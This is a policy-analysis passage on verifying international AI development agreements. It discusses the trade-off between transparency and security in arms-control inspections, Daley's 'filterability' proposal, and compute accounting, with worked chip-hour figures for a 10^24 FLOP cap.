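Inspectors who can confirm that a state is complying may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state might arm in secret and another wants assurance that it won't. If we ignore the discounting of future payoffs, a deal without inspections can hold when

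[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret work succeeds, after which everyone finds out, and τ is the chance that the other side detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states save by having a deal. G is how much better off the cheater would be if it armed than if it were caught and punished, and k is the cost of the secret work.

If λ = 0.1, S = 1, G = 5 and k = 0.1, the temptation to cheat is 0.4. If spies alone would detect the work with probability 0.05, the expected punishment is 0.145, which is less than the temptation, so the deal fails. If inspections raised the probability of detection to 0.4 and revealed nothing else, the expected punishment would be 0.46 and the deal could hold. But if inspectors also learned enough about the state's defences, the inspecting side might do better to break the deal and attack.

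Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three historical cases. Iraq obstructed inspectors after the 1991 war because it believed the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without inspections. Limits on large warships succeeded because spies could check compliance. During the Cold War, most American and Soviet agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

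A state that refuses inspection of its data centers may still be complying with an agreement, because it might be protecting commercial secrets or military work that the agreement allows. A cheater can give the same excuse for staying opaque as a hedger who gives it honestly.

Daley applies the trade-off to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Even by checking these declarations, monitors might learn how quickly a country could mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do military work. Better monitoring software would catch more violations but also extract more secrets from the same records. Fearing this, the inspected state would release less data, and the other side, now less certain, would demand more access.

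Technical improvements cannot fully settle how much access is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspection.

Daley proposes that negotiators design for "filterability". Monitors would receive only the information needed to check compliance, and the inspected state could verify what they collected and kept. He concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government. Domestic politics may also help at times. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Jane Vaynman argues that the uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms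 control possible.

### Verifying distance instead of intent

Inspectors may be able to verify how far a government is from a limit, even when it has not decided what to do and they can't verify its intentions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "compute accounting", in which a data center records what its chips do and inspectors check the records. The data center has to show that its unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

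A run at the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100s at their full speed of roughly 990 trillion operations a second. A data center with 10,000 of these chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors verify 97 percent of those hours, the remaining 216,000 are too few for the run, but if they verify only 95 percent, the remaining 360,000 are enough.

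The margin shrinks as computing capacity grows. With 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to verify more than 99.6 percent of a month's work. Unverified hours also add up, so an operator could spread a forbidden run over several months. A higher cap would be much easier to verify this way but would allow more capable models.

This approach suits an undecided hedger because nobody has to establish why the state built its data centers, which would be difficult when military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart. The state could keep its intentions private, as Japan does, but it would have to give up most of its ambiguity about capability.

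Compute accounting cannot cover chips that inspectors do not know about, and better algorithms would reduce the number of chip-hours needed for a dangerous model. Compute accounting must also work quickly. Daley warns that detecting a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning". Monitoring therefore has to continue during training, and the parties need to agree beforehand how to respond.

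Negotiators could also increase the distance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the rest of the data center. They could still process customers' text requests but could not efficiently join a large training run. A government that decided to break the agreement would have to replace those connections first, and inspectors could see that work before training began.
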